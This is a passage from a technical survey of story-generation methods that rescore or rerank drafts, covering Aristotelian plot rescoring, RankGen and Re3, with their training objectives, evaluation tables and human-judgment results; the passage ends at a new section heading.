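| Events, verbs shuffled | 76.1 | 75.0 | 95.8 |
| Character | 64.1 | 76.0 | 92.3 |
| Relevance | 55.2 | 56.0 | 89.3 |

Verb shuffling was the easiest task for the n-gram model, as the researchers had expected. Shuffling can leave a verb without the object it needs, and the resulting grammatical error makes the plot easy to detect. Shuffling between sentences looked almost impossible for the two weaker models to detect, but RoBERTa got it right 96.6% of the time. The researchers used RoBERTa for all five discriminators.

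A strong model's high score may come from a giveaway that n-grams cannot detect. The entity numbers may be one. In the sample plot released with the code, the numbers from 0 to 7 first appear in ascending order, whereas the shuffled campfire plot opens with entities 3, 8, 5, 11 and 13. A model could learn that high numbers near the beginning mean a shuffled plot, without understanding the events. N-grams would mostly miss this because they don't record position. The accuracies alone cannot show whether RoBERTa relied on the numbers, but this possibility makes the 96.6% score weaker evidence that it understood events.

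### Rescoring during the search

The system does not write several complete plots and pick one. It scores unfinished plots as it writes them, using the weighted committee of discriminators from *Learning to Write*. According to the instructions that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues published with their code, each step works as follows:

1. The plot model proposes several possible next tokens.
2. The system joins the prompt, the plot so far and each proposed token, and gives the result to the RoBERTa discriminators.
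3. It multiplies each discriminator's score by its weight and adds the results to the plot model's log probabilities.

The total, f(x, z), follows the usual scoring rule, and each discriminator's score is its estimate of the probability that the plot is a genuine one. The system learns the weights on plots that it has kept aside. It compares a generated plot with the human plot for the same prompt, position by position, and incurs a penalty wherever the generated one has the higher total:

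L = Σ max( 0, f(x, z_gen) − f(x, z_human) )

The sum runs over the positions in the plot. Where the human plot already scores higher, the penalty is zero and does not change the weights. *Learning to Write* penalised differences in either direction.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for the most beautiful end to the universe. Without rescoring, the plot model wrote a jumble in which the universe ends, someone sees someone else, the last human lives and a universe of life is left. With rescoring by the discriminators, it wrote a sequence that a reader can follow, in which light fills the sky, there is a bright flash, the stars grow and then fade, and one star is dying.

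The story from the second plot keeps to the sequence, but its prose is clumsy. It keeps repeating "bright" and "flash" and ends with "Finally, it looked at me with its eyes. One dying star." The discriminators had no influence over these sentences, so they could not discourage the repetition.

### What the judges preferred

The human evaluation compared five systems on 110 prompts. Three used BART: one wrote directly from the prompt, one from a plot without rescoring, and one from a rescored plot. The other two were earlier systems that drew on collections of common-sense knowledge. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged the stories for each prompt.

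Many prompts on the forum are variations on the same idea, most often aliens, so a model may have seen nearly the same prompt in training. The researchers therefore excluded the 72% of test prompts that closely matched training prompts. They also checked that workers were paying attention by asking them a simple yes-or-no question about each prompt, and about 15% failed.

At first the workers read all five stories for a prompt and rated each from 1 to 5 for relevance and for overall quality. The two earlier systems scored very badly because they sometimes produced nonsense. Among the BART systems, the one with rescored plots scored highest on relevance and the one without a plot scored highest on quality, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues labelled the result "Inconclusive!" in their slides. They suspected that workers who had to read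 five long stories defaulted to ratings near the middle of the scale.

The researchers then showed workers two stories at a time and asked which was better, taking the majority vote of three. Workers preferred the stories from rescored plots significantly more often than those from either of the other BART systems, on both relevance and overall quality. Karpinska and colleagues, using stories from the same forum, also found that side-by-side reading made workers more discerning, so switching to this format after the ratings had failed to separate the systems was not necessarily a search for a favourable result.

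The workers also rated their confidence, and on the 8% of prompts where it was highest, they preferred the rescored system every time for quality and all but once for relevance. Some prompts were too difficult for any of the systems, including one about a world in which everything is written in poetry and another about a protagonist who might be either a hero or a villain. A list of events doesn't specify writing style, which the first prompt requires, or control what the reader knows, which the second requires.

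The automatic measurements give little support to the workers' preference. Stories from rescored and ordinary plots had almost the same variety of vocabulary and repeated three-word phrases about equally often. However, these measures are a poor guide, since one of the two systems that produced nonsense had the most varied vocabulary.

The workers' preferences also covered more than plot coherence. Their instructions defined a better story as more coherent, more interesting and more relevant to the title, so a vote for quality could reflect any of these. The researchers cut the stories to 250 words and told the workers not to worry about the endings. A plot could therefore win without reaching a resolution, even though reaching one is one of the main reasons to plan a story in advance.

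Another story for the new-season prompt was one of the rescored system's clearest wins, with an average confidence of 4.67 out of 5. It keeps to the subject of the Earth and its weather, while the competing stories drift into empty dialogue and a vanished family. It also contradicts itself in the lines "The sun, shining bright. There was no sun." Workers could prefer the story for staying on topic despite this contradiction.

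### How far the plots improved

The generated plots remained much poorer than human ones. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the number of different words with the total number of words. The ratio was 1.52 for ordinary generated plots, 1.81 for rescored plots and 3.59 for human plots, so rescoring closed about a seventh of the gap. Even that may overstate the improvement, because rescored plots were shorter than ordinary ones (168 tokens on average, compared with 199) and shorter texts tend to repeat fewer words. Human plots had the most varied vocabulary even though they averaged 371 tokens. Rescored plots also had slightly fewer characters and other entities than ordinary ones (7.49 compared with 8.25), while human plots had 9.26.

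The story model left out part of each plot. About 72% of the words in a rescored plot appeared in the story in the right order, compared with about 75% for an ordinary plot. If the missing words include the event that connects two others, a sound plot can still become an incoherent story. The researchers expected rescoring to help more with a story model that followed its plot more closely, but they did not test this. Peng reports the same weakness in an earlier system, whose stories used slightly less than 80% of the planned keywords. Her group later explored models that build a text around required words instead of writing from left to right.

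Peng also describes a later version of the plots that labels pairs of events as "before", "after" or "vague", which helped a system write flashbacks. The 2020 plots record only the order in which a story tells its events, so a discriminator has to infer from the verbs alone whether an early event is out of place or part of a flashback.

It is also unclear which discriminators are responsible for the improvement. The researchers used automatic measures to test the plots each one produced separately. The discriminator based on shuffling between sentences did best on its own, and all five together did better still. But the researchers did not ask people to judge stories from a system with only one discriminator, a test that had changed the conclusions about *Learning to Write*. Repeating the 2020 experiment exactly would take some guesswork, since the published code lists four discriminators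 and the paper describes five.

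## RankGen (2022): a ranking model trained on books

Aristotelian rescoring applied its discriminators to a shorthand of events, and a second model then lost part of each plot while turning the shorthand into prose. Scoring the prose directly avoids that step. *Toward Better Storylines with Sentence-Level Language Models* (Ippolito, Grangier and colleagues, 2020) did this with single sentences. Given the story so far, its model picks the most likely next sentence from a large set written by people, rather than generating one. RankGen, which Krishna and colleagues released two years later, scores longer passages that a language model has written.

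### Choosing the next sentence

Since every candidate is already fluent, the sentence model only has to learn which one fits. An existing language model, BERT, turns each sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers. A small network reads the embeddings of the story so far and produces a list h, its prediction of the next sentence's embedding. The model then takes the dot product of h with each candidate's embedding e, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It converts these scores into probabilities:

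P(sentence i comes next) = exp(eᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ · h)

The network chooses among whole sentences much as a base model chooses among tokens. It is small enough to train in under two hours while comparing about 96,000 candidates at once.

Ippolito and colleagues trained their model on 98,000 five-sentence stories about everyday life, then tested it on the Story Cloze task, which gives four sentences and asks which of two endings is coherent. The model chose correctly 73.0% of the time. GPT-2 with 355 million parameters scored 55.4% when it chose the ending it gave the higher probability. Some of that gap comes from how the probability of an ending is calculated. Krishna and colleagues averaged it over the ending's tokens and got 66.7% from the same size of GPT-2.

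Finding the real ending among 98,000 is much harder. The model ranked it in the top ten 10.3% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. For a story about Ellen, who learns two hundred words from the dictionary, its first choice was the real ending, in which she can't wait to use them. But for a story in which Becky wraps herself in a blanket on a cold night, it ranked a sentence about Laura shivering in one above the real ending. For a story about a man who keeps up his grandfather's fishing tradition, it chose an ending about Greg and golf. BERT's embeddings for similar names and similar sports are close together, so the model could hardly distinguish them. This is a serious weakness for scoring stories, because a story's characters need to stay consistent.

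The researchers also ran the test on self-published novels, with eight sentences of context. Among 10,000 random candidates, the real next sentence ranked in the top ten 22.5% of the time. When the candidates all came from the same book, the figure fell to 7.8%, even though an average book in the collection has only about 6,400 sentences. Wrong answers from the same book are evidently much harder to reject, and RankGen uses them in training.

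A fixed set of sentences will rarely contain the one that a new story needs. Ippolito and colleagues hoped to add a second step that would adapt the chosen sentence to its context. Some later models generate the next sentence instead of choosing it from a set. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) predicts the sentence's embedding and decodes it into text, and *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) adapts an ordinary language model to work in a similar way. RankGen still chooses among candidates, but a base model writes them for each story.

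### Two kinds of wrong continuation

RankGen is a 1.2-billion-parameter encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers and cannot write. It encodes the prefix as one list, p, and the continuation as another, c, and uses their dot product, p · c, as the score. Because RankGen encodes the two texts separately, a small clash between them, such as a changed name, affects the score only if both lists preserve the detail.

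Each training example consists of a 256-word prefix, its real continuation of 10 to 128 words, and a machine-written continuation of the same prefix. To produce the machine-written continuations, Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on half of their data and had it continue the prefixes in the other half.

The same-book negatives require no extra work. RankGen trains on batches of 1,536 examples, all from one document, so the real continuation of each prefix also serves as a wrong answer for the other 1,535. The training objective is contrastive, meaning that it compares the right answer with many wrong ones at once:

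P(cᵢ | pᵢ) = exp(pᵢ · cᵢ) / ( Σⱼ exp(pᵢ · cⱼ) + Σⱼ exp(pᵢ · gⱼ) )

loss = −Σᵢ log P(cᵢ | pᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the real continuation of prefix pᵢ, the other c's are passages from elsewhere in the document, and the g's are the machine-written continuations. The fraction is the real continuation's share of the total, and training pushes it toward 1. If the only candidates are the real continuation with a score of 5, a machine-written one with 4 and a passage from another chapter with 3, the real one's share is 67%. If training lowers the machine-written score to 2, the share rises to 84%.

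With a full batch, each prefix has about 3,000 wrong answers. Training with more wrong answers makes RankGen better at recognising the real text, as Ippolito and colleagues had found with sentences. In one test, RankGen had to find the real continuation among all the passages of a book, about 2,500 on average. A version trained in batches of 256 ranked the real continuation first 24.3% of the time, compared with 41.5% for a version trained in batches of 1,536. The larger batches improved the text selected from a base model's drafts much less, from 85.8 to 87.3 on the 100-point measure described below.

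The choice of negatives also affects how repetitive the selected drafts are. In ordinary samples, 19.5% of tokens repeated one of the previous 20 tokens, compared with 15.4% in human text. Selecting drafts with a version trained only on machine-written negatives lowered this to 17.8%, while a version trained only on same-book negatives gave 20.0%.

Earlier energy-based models, which score whole sequences, had already used machine-written negatives on a smaller scale. Such negatives can be too easy to tell from human writing. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that directly contrasting human stories with those of recent models made training converge quickly but produced poor scorers, mainly because the two kinds of story differed so much in quality and surface features. They avoided this by having models write both stories in each pair and showing the human continuation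 to only one of the models. RankGen's same-book negatives partly guard against the same problem, because humans wrote both the correct continuation and the negatives, so the ranking model can't use authorship to tell them apart.

### Recognising the real continuation

Krishna and colleagues justified both kinds of negative by showing that base models handle them badly. GPT-2 XL ranked the human text above a machine-written one in only 26.5% of cases. The figure was 1.7% on books when GPT-2 XL itself had generated the machine text, and 45.1% when a T5-XXL fine-tuned on books had generated it. Much of the failure therefore comes from GPT-2 XL ranking its own text too highly, which is unsurprising because a model samples text to which it assigns high probability. RankGen, trained on books with both kinds of negative, selected the human continuation 92.0% of the time on books and 74.9% on Wikipedia.

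Human stories are still hard for newer models to predict. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares each model's own continuation with a human one of the same length and reports significantly lower uncertainty in the model's. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) similarly reports that human stories were substantially less predictable than machine-written ones under every model used to measure them. A base model's probability therefore remains a doubtful guide to which continuation a good writer would choose.

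The researchers also tested people on same-document negatives. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each scorer preferred the real continuation to a passage from elsewhere in the document. The researchers found the hard passages by scoring every 128-word stretch of the document with a trained RankGen and using those it ranked highest.

| Scorer | Books, random passage | Wikipedia, random passage | Books, hard passage | Wikipedia, hard passage |
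|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting shared words | 79.4 | 69.1 | 55.9 | 51.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 72.9 | 63.3 | 54.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-3 | 77.3 | 67.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| RankGen, trained on books | 99.1 | 92.3 | 78.0 | 71.4 |
| People | 94.5 | 91.0 | 82.0 | 90.5 |

RankGen did slightly better than people on random passages, but these evidently contain easy clues, because counting the words that a passage shares with the prefix beat GPT-3. People did better than RankGen on the hard passages, by a wide margin on Wikipedia, which this version of RankGen had not seen in training. People's accuracy on Wikipedia was barely lower for hard passages than for random ones.

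Plain probabilities understated the base models' ability to pick the right continuation, because a common phrase has a high probability after almost any prefix. Dividing a continuation's probability after the prefix by its probability without the prefix corrects for this. With ten wrong passages from the same book, the correction raised GPT-2 medium's accuracy from 25.5% to 62.3%. RankGen reached 94.4% on this task, so training a separate scorer still helped a great deal.

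### Reranking once or every 20 tokens

The simplest way to use RankGen is best-of-N, with 20 continuations of 128 tokens. Its second method is a beam search over short stretches of text:

1. The base model writes ten different versions of the next 20 tokens for each text in the beam.
2. RankGen scores every resulting continuation, from its first token to its latest, against the original prefix.
3. The system keeps the two best and goes back to the first step.

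The beam starts with only the prefix, so the first round has ten candidates and each later round has 20. A continuation of 128 tokens takes seven rounds. If a draft drifts off topic after 40 tokens, the search can drop it there and use the remaining rounds to extend a better one, whereas best-of-N accepts or rejects all 128 tokens together.

*Learning to Write* added its discriminators' scores to the base model's log probability. RankGen ranks candidates by its own score alone, and the base model only generates them. Leaving out the base model's probability may be better, because when Krishna and colleagues used it to pick among 20 drafts, the result was worse than taking a single draft. But without it, only the base model's sampling keeps out nonsense that happens to score highly, and the researchers warn that someone who deliberately searched for such nonsense might find it.

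### MAUVE and the results on books

The main automatic measure was MAUVE, which compares a large collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human ones. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed it to detect when a model produces text that people would hardly ever write, such as endless repetition, and when it fails to produce the full range of what people do write.

To calculate MAUVE, a language model first turns every text in both collections into an embedding. A clustering program sorts the embeddings into groups of similar texts, and the share of each collection in each group gives two distributions, P for human text and Q for machine text. KL divergence measures how badly one distribution matches another, but it becomes infinite if one collection has texts in a group where the other has none. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each distribution with a mixture of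 the two:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

point on the curve = ( exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)) )

In this formula, λ is the proportion of human text in the mixture, and c is a scaling constant. Changing λ from 0 to 1 traces a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. A score of 1 means that the distributions are identical. Krishna and colleagues multiply the score by 100.

They tested four base models: GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL, a T5-XXL trained on web text and another T5-XXL fine-tuned on books. The books came from PG19, a collection of older works from Project Gutenberg. The version of RankGen in the table was trained on books, Wikipedia, news and web text. The first column of figures averages all the tests. The other columns show separate results for Wikipedia, for the three general base models on books, and for the model fine-tuned on books.

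| Method | All tests | Wikipedia | Books, general models | Books, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nucleus sample | 77.3 | 77.3 | 72.4 | 92.6 |
| Best of 20 by shared words | 79.7 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 93.6 |
| Best of 20 by RankGen | 83.4 | 87.4 | 74.6 | 93.6 |
| RankGen beam search | 85.0 | 90.2 | 75.7 | 92.2 |

Most of the improvement from 77.3 to 85.0 comes from Wikipedia. On books, the general models gained about three points. The fine-tuned model gained one point from reranking, and with beam search it scored slightly below a single sample. Differences this small may be noise, since repeated runs of one model on Wikipedia had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The researchers also chose the number of samples and the 20-token interval based on MAUVE scores on Wikipedia, which may have slightly favoured the Wikipedia results.

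Fine-tuning the base model raised scores on books far more than RankGen did. A single sample from the T5-XXL trained on web text scored 69.7 on books, and one from the T5-XXL fine-tuned on books scored 92.6. Some of this gain must come from matching period style, because the comparison texts were old books too. A discriminator trained only on books, with only machine-written negatives, raised the fine-tuned model to 95.0, its best result. A similarly fine-tuned T5-XXL had written those negatives, so the discriminator had learned from the faults of a nearly identical model. Averaged over all the tests, though, the discriminators trained on books did best with both kinds of negative (82.6), followed by same-book negatives alone (81.4) and machine-written ones alone (80.2).

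A better sampling rule could also match the beam search on books. Eta sampling, which came out later in 2022, truncates the token list. With GPT-2 XL, it scored 77.7 without a discriminator, compared with 77.0 for RankGen's beam search and 79.0 for using RankGen to pick the best of 20 untruncated samples.

MAUVE scores are weak evidence about the order of events in a story. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, replaced ten consecutive tokens in human-written Wikipedia paragraphs with random ones. With MAUVE's default embeddings, which Krishna and colleagues also used, the score fell by 1.3% when the random tokens were at the start, 6.5% in the middle and 99.4% at the end. Switching sentences around did not reliably lower the score either. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*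 (2022) is more favourable, finding that MAUVE's clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but ignore several surface changes.

MAUVE scores can also differ from human judgments. RankGen scored much higher on MAUVE than contrastive search, a decoding method that discourages repetition, which scored only 54.0 on books with GPT-2 XL. But *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) reports a test in which MAUVE ranked contrastive search well below other methods and human judges did not. RankGen's lead over contrastive search is therefore uncertain without a human comparison.

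### What the annotators preferred

For their human study, Krishna and colleagues recruited eight annotators, seven of them English teachers or writers, instead of using Mechanical Turk workers. Each had to pass a screening test of 20 pairs, which about half of the freelancers interviewed failed. The annotators read a prefix and two continuations, one from RankGen's beam search and one from nucleus sampling, without knowing which was which. They chose the better one and explained why in one to three sentences. Three annotators judged each of the 200 pairs, half from books and half from Wikipedia.

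By majority vote, the three annotators preferred RankGen in 74.5% of pairs. They preferred it more often when the text came from GPT-2 medium (81.0%) than when it came from the much larger T5-XXL trained on web text (68.0%), so a better base model left less for RankGen to improve. All three annotators agreed on 51% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

On books alone the figure was 74.0%, almost the same as on Wikipedia, although MAUVE had shown a much smaller gain on books. Readers evidently noticed an improvement on books that MAUVE scores mostly did not reflect. The study did not include the base model fine-tuned on books, so it did not test whether readers would have noticed an improvement in that case too.

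The annotators' reasons are more informative than the totals. In 81% of the explanations that favoured RankGen, they mentioned how the continuation related to the prefix:

| Main reason for preferring RankGen | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| More relevant to the prefix | 37.7% |
| Better continuity, flow or chronology | 31.6% |
| Better common sense | 8.0% |
| Does not contradict the prefix | 6.8% |
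| Closer in style to the prefix | 4.7% |
| Less repetitive | 4.7% |
| More grammatical | 3.1% |
| Fewer contradictions within the continuation | 1.7% |
| More coherent, or another reason | 1.7% |

RankGen mainly kept the text on its subject and made the transition from the prompt smoother. Only 8.5% of the explanations mentioned contradictions of either kind, perhaps partly because a passage of 80 to 100 words leaves little room for them.

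One pair continues a story by Elizabeth Gaskell in which a couple are quarrelling in dialect and the man has just turned pale with rage. The nucleus sample continues with "my love" and talk of going away. RankGen's choice begins, "Take heed how thou handlest thy words in the future." Both quoted annotators preferred the RankGen continuation for its style, and one added that endearments made no sense in the middle of an argument.

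Sometimes annotators preferred RankGen's choice only because the other text was worse. In a boys' adventure novel, an injured young man wakes up in a tree above a river, says that he remembers now, and is asked what he remembers. In the nucleus sample, someone claims to have been a slave for four hundred years. RankGen's choice at least answers the question, but in it the friends discuss a suicide attempt and one of them is told that he is not dead. All three annotators preferred RankGen's choice, and one explained that the nucleus sample had nothing to do with the story.

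### Time and length

Scoring text with RankGen takes between 1% and 10% as long as writing it, so most of the added time goes to writing drafts that the system throws away. On the researchers' hardware, a single sample took 0.8 seconds, 20 samples with reranking took 2.5 seconds, and the best beam search took 5.9 seconds, about seven times as long as the single sample. The base model can write all the drafts in a round at the same time, but each round has to wait for the previous round's scores. Going from one draft to ten brought the largest gain, and there was little improvement beyond about 60.

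Krishna and colleagues suggested avoiding the waste by training the base model to write what RankGen would have chosen. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) does something similar with a different scorer. It trains the open model Qwen3.5-27B by reinforcement learning on 2,290 passages from Project Gutenberg books, each with the author's own continuation as a reference, with another language model scoring its attempts against written criteria. In the researchers' own blind comparison, the trained model won 19 times out of 20, though this was a very small test. Once trained, such a model needs to write only one draft.

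RankGen's main tests all used 256-token prefixes and 128-token continuations, so they measure whether a paragraph follows from the preceding page, not whether a whole story is coherent. The researchers kept the texts short because people find long machine-written passages hard to evaluate. RankGen also helped with other prefix lengths in tests on Wikipedia with GPT-2 medium, but those tests did not use longer continuations. If chapter one mentions that Ilse can't swim and she dives into the river in chapter six, a scorer given only the preceding page can't detect the inconsistency. *Re3* (2022) used reranking to generate stories of about 2,000 words.

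The ChapterBreak experiment came closer to the structure of a book. In it, a model reads the end of a chapter and picks the real opening of the next from six passages in the same work. On published books, RankGen was right 64.3% of the time, while the best ordinary language model the researchers ran scored 28.6%. On fan fiction, RankGen scored 39.5%, and a method that counted shared words scored 28.7%. RankGen again saw only the last 256 tokens of the chapter, and the test involved recognising an opening that a human author had already written.

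## Re3 (2022): reranking passages in 2,000-word stories

RankGen's main tests covered 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph. *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) applied reranking to stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. The system (short for Recursive Reprompting and Revision) writes a story in 12 passages and chooses each passage from ten drafts. It used the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and limited it to 1,024 tokens at a time, including the passage it was writing, so by the end of a story the prompt left out most of the earlier text.

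### Four stages

Yang and colleagues designed Re3 to imitate how a person might write a long text, by planning it, drafting it, redoing the passages that don't work and then correcting details.

In the planning stage, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions expands a short premise into a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline. One premise is about a law graduate who returns home to start her career and struggles with a broken justice system. The plan names her Liza Turner, gives her an older sister called Peyton and sets the story in a small American town.

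In the drafting stage, GPT-3 writes four passages of 256 tokens for each outline point. For every passage, the system builds a new prompt containing descriptions of the characters relevant at that moment, the outline points already covered, a short summary of recent events, the current outline point and the full text of the previous passage. Earlier events therefore get much less detail, and one from a thousand words back may appear only as a line of the outline.

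The rewriting stage picks one of ten drafts of the passage. The editing stage then looks for character details that contradict earlier ones and tries to correct them before the system moves on to the next passage.

### Choosing one draft in ten

The rewriting stage uses two classifiers and a set of simple rules to rerank passages. Despite its name, it does not change their wording. Yang and colleagues added it because GPT-3's first attempt at a passage was often poor, even with the plan in the prompt.

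The coherence classifier estimates whether a passage follows from the text before it. Its training data came from WritingPrompts, the Reddit story collection also used for Aristotelian rescoring. The researchers cut the stories into stretches of up to 1,000 tokens and treated the end of each stretch, up to 200 tokens, as the true continuation of the rest. For negative examples, they replaced the true continuation with one from elsewhere in the same story or from a different story. They fine-tuned Longformer, a language model designed for long inputs, to tell true continuations from substituted ones.

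These swapped passages resemble RankGen's same-book negatives, but Re3's classifier was trained without machine-written negatives, so its training data included none of GPT-3's mistakes.

The relevance classifier has the same design, but it compares a passage with the current outline point. WritingPrompts contains no outlines, so a smaller GPT-3 model wrote brief summaries of 200-token passages to use in their place. Negative examples paired a passage with the summary of a different one. The training set had only 2,000 examples.

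The rules discard drafts with faults that a program can find without any training:

- The draft is empty.
- It repeats five or more words in a row, either from itself or from the prompt, or contains two nearly identical sentences.
- It includes signs of commentary, such as a heading or the word "copyright".
- It uses "I", "we" or "you" outside quotation marks, since the researchers wanted every story in the third person.

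The system adds the two classifiers' scores and keeps the draft with the highest total. Yang's (2023) thesis, *Controlling Long-Form Large Language Model Outputs*, gives an example with two drafts from Liza's story. Liza has just carried her things into the family home and is wondering whether Peyton is in. In the draft that scores −1.7, she decides to spend the evening in one of New York City's many bars, although the story is set in a small town. In the draft that scores 2.0, she supposes that Peyton is working late at a restaurant. The winning draft still calls it "his restaurant", although Peyton is Liza's sister, and this error is left for the editing stage.

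Re3 commits to one passage at each step and cannot return to a rejected draft, whereas RankGen's beam search carried two texts forward. Re3 is also wasteful, since GPT-3 processed about 34,500 tokens for a story of about 3,000. Each story cost a few dollars.

For a 7,500-word demonstration story, Yang and colleagues also used the classifiers to decide when to move to the next outline point. The system moved on when the best new passage scored clearly worse than the one before it. In the main experiments, it always moved on after four passages.

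### Re3 against GPT-3 alone

The researchers mainly compared Re3 with GPT-3 writing without a plan, reranking or editing. This baseline also produced 256 tokens at a time, but its prompt contained only the premise and the story so far, and the researchers cut the beginning of the prompt once it exceeded 768 tokens. They call this a rolling window.

The Re3 evaluation used 100 generated premises and showed Mechanical Turk workers one story from each system for each premise. Three workers compared each pair of stories and chose which had the more coherent overarching plot, which was closer to the premise and which was more interesting. For each question, they could also answer that both stories were about equally good or that neither was good. They also marked each story for writing problems and guessed whether a person had written it.

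| Judgement | GPT-3 alone | Re3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent plot | 45.7% | 60.0% |
| Relevant to the premise | 44.0% | 64.0% |
| Interesting | 45.0% | 54.3% |
| Written by a person | 74.0% | 83.3% |

All of these differences except the one for interest were statistically significant. An answer of "both" evidently counted in favour of both systems, since the two figures for coherence add up to more than 100%. Re3's 60.0% therefore depends on the competing story and is not the share of stories that met a fixed standard of coherence. The figure ranged from 56.0% to 63.3% when the researchers compared Re3 with weakened versions of itself. The gap of 14 points is easier to interpret because it equals the share of answers that preferred Re3 minus the share that preferred GPT-3 alone.

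The baseline was at a particular disadvantage on relevance because the premise came first in its prompt, so truncation would have removed it after about three passages. Re3's prompt always included the current outline point. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on long WritingPrompts stories did slightly better than plain GPT-3, but Re3 still beat it on coherence, 60.0% to 48.7%.

In one premise, Sarah, who has been content with a small inheritance, discovers that she is a millionaire and feels guilty. In the story by GPT-3 alone, an unnamed narrator finds a bag containing over a million dollars in cash. Late in the story, a new heading, "The Story Behind The Cash: Part Two", introduces a tale about other people. In Re3's story, Sarah learns of her fortune, tries out her new life and is overcome by guilt, as the outline requires. But her father is dead at the beginning and later seems to be alive,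 and her inheritance turns into a lottery win.

The workers may well have missed such details. They were told to "quickly read or skim" the two stories, which together ran to more than 4,000 words, with an estimated five minutes for the whole task. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07 for coherence and 0.05 for relevance (0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement). Careless answers tend to hide a difference between two systems rather than create one, so Re3's lead on coherence and relevance is probably real. But skimmers can easily miss a contradiction between sentences a thousand words apart, so the ratings are much weaker evidence about factual consistency.

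### What reranking contributed

Yang and colleagues then removed one stage at a time and had separate groups of workers compare each reduced system with the full one.

| Stage removed | Coherent: reduced system | Coherent: full system | Relevant: reduced system | Relevant: full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 46.7% | 63.3% | 50.7% | 63.7% |
| Rewriting | 42.3% | 56.0% | 42.7% | 63.3% |
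| Editing | 60.3% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Reranking drafts mattered about as much as having a plan. Without reranking, Re3 did about 14 points worse on coherence and 21 points worse on relevance, and both differences were significant. Putting an outline in the prompt was evidently not enough to make GPT-3 follow it.

The improvement cannot be attributed to the classifiers alone, because removing the rewriting stage also removed the rules. Workers reported jarring changes in narration or style in 43% of stories without the stage and 26% of stories with it. The rule against first-person narration could explain much of that difference, and a switch from "she" to "I" may also make a story seem incoherent. Workers found 38% of stories confusing without the stage and 25% with it, a drop that is harder to attribute to the rules alone. Yang and colleagues did not test the rules without the classifiers,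 or either classifier alone, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

Reranking also did not always keep a story on its outline. In one outline, Shannon is transported to the 19th century and meets a man called Jaxon, but the story opens with Shannon hurrying along a sidewalk to meet her friend Hannah, and Jaxon first appears as Hannah's partner. Reranking can't select the planned event if none of the ten drafts contains it, and the system moves on after four passages even if the event is still missing. The outline did help the story recover in later passages, where Shannon tells Jaxon that she is from the future and must return to her own time.

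Factual consistency did not improve. Workers marked 34% of stories as inconsistent without the rewriting stage and 35% with it.

### The search for contradictions

Yang and colleagues had expected to need a separate stage for contradictions. A classifier can judge a passage against the one before it, but a contradiction may involve any two sentences in the story. A story of 150 sentences has 11,175 pairs, so a detector that wrongly flagged one pair in a hundred would raise more than a hundred false alarms. The entailment discriminator of 2018 already had this problem within a single paragraph.

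The editing stage reduces the number of comparisons by keeping a record for each character. After each new passage, GPT-3 lists facts about the characters in it, and a smaller version of the model turns the facts into entries such as "gender: female" or "workplace: restaurant". If a passage gives a new value for an existing entry, an entailment model estimates whether the old and new values conflict. If it predicts a conflict, an editing model is told to restore the earlier fact. In Liza's story, Peyton's record lists her as female, so the editing model replaces "his restaurant" with "her restaurant".

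The researchers tested the detector separately from the editor. They had GPT-3 generate a setup (a premise, a setting and some characters) and then a second setup that changed one character. In one example, Beth is Julie's mother in the original setup and her best friend in the altered one. GPT-3 then wrote a short story for each setup. The researchers paired each setup with both stories, which gave two consistent pairs and two contradictory ones, where the story had been written for the other setup. The test used 50 such sets, for a total of 200 pairs.

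The detectors returned a probability of contradiction for each pair, which the researchers evaluated by ROC-AUC. This measure is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen contradictory pair a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one:

ROC-AUC = P( score of contradictory pair > score of consistent pair )

Ties count as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

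| Detector | What it compares | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain entailment | Every setup sentence with every story sentence | 0.528 |
| Entailment with retrieval | Each story sentence with the most relevant setup sentence | 0.610 |
| Structured detector | Entries in the character records | 0.684 |

There are 10,000 ways to match one of the 100 contradictory pairs with one of the 100 consistent ones. By making fewer, better-chosen comparisons, the structured detector ranked the contradictory pair higher in about 6,840 of them, compared with about 5,280 for plain entailment and 5,000 for guessing.

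Even so, 0.684 is a low score for a fairly easy test. Half of the pairs contained a contradiction, always in a character's description, and the two stories the researchers printed are under 200 words long. Yang and colleagues expected the structured detector's lead to grow with longer texts, but they did not test this.

The editing stage did not improve the coherence or relevance of full stories. Workers marked 29% of stories as inconsistent with editing and 26% without editing, a difference that was not significant. They found fewer stories confusing when editing was used (22% compared with 28%), but this was one significant result among several measures on which agreement among workers was very low.

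Errors accumulated at each step. The detector missed contradictions unrelated to a character's attributes, and it sometimes flagged legitimate changes, such as a character growing older or changing jobs. It also assumed one value per entry, so a character who made a second friend could trigger a false alarm. The editing model could fix an isolated detail but had trouble with larger changes, and it sometimes made unrequested additions. These steps took a lot of computation, including most of the roughly 360 calls per story to the smaller GPT-3. Re3's successor, DOC, dropped the editing stage, and Yang reports that it still improved on Re3's plot coherence by 22.5 points.

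### Fitting in and contradicting

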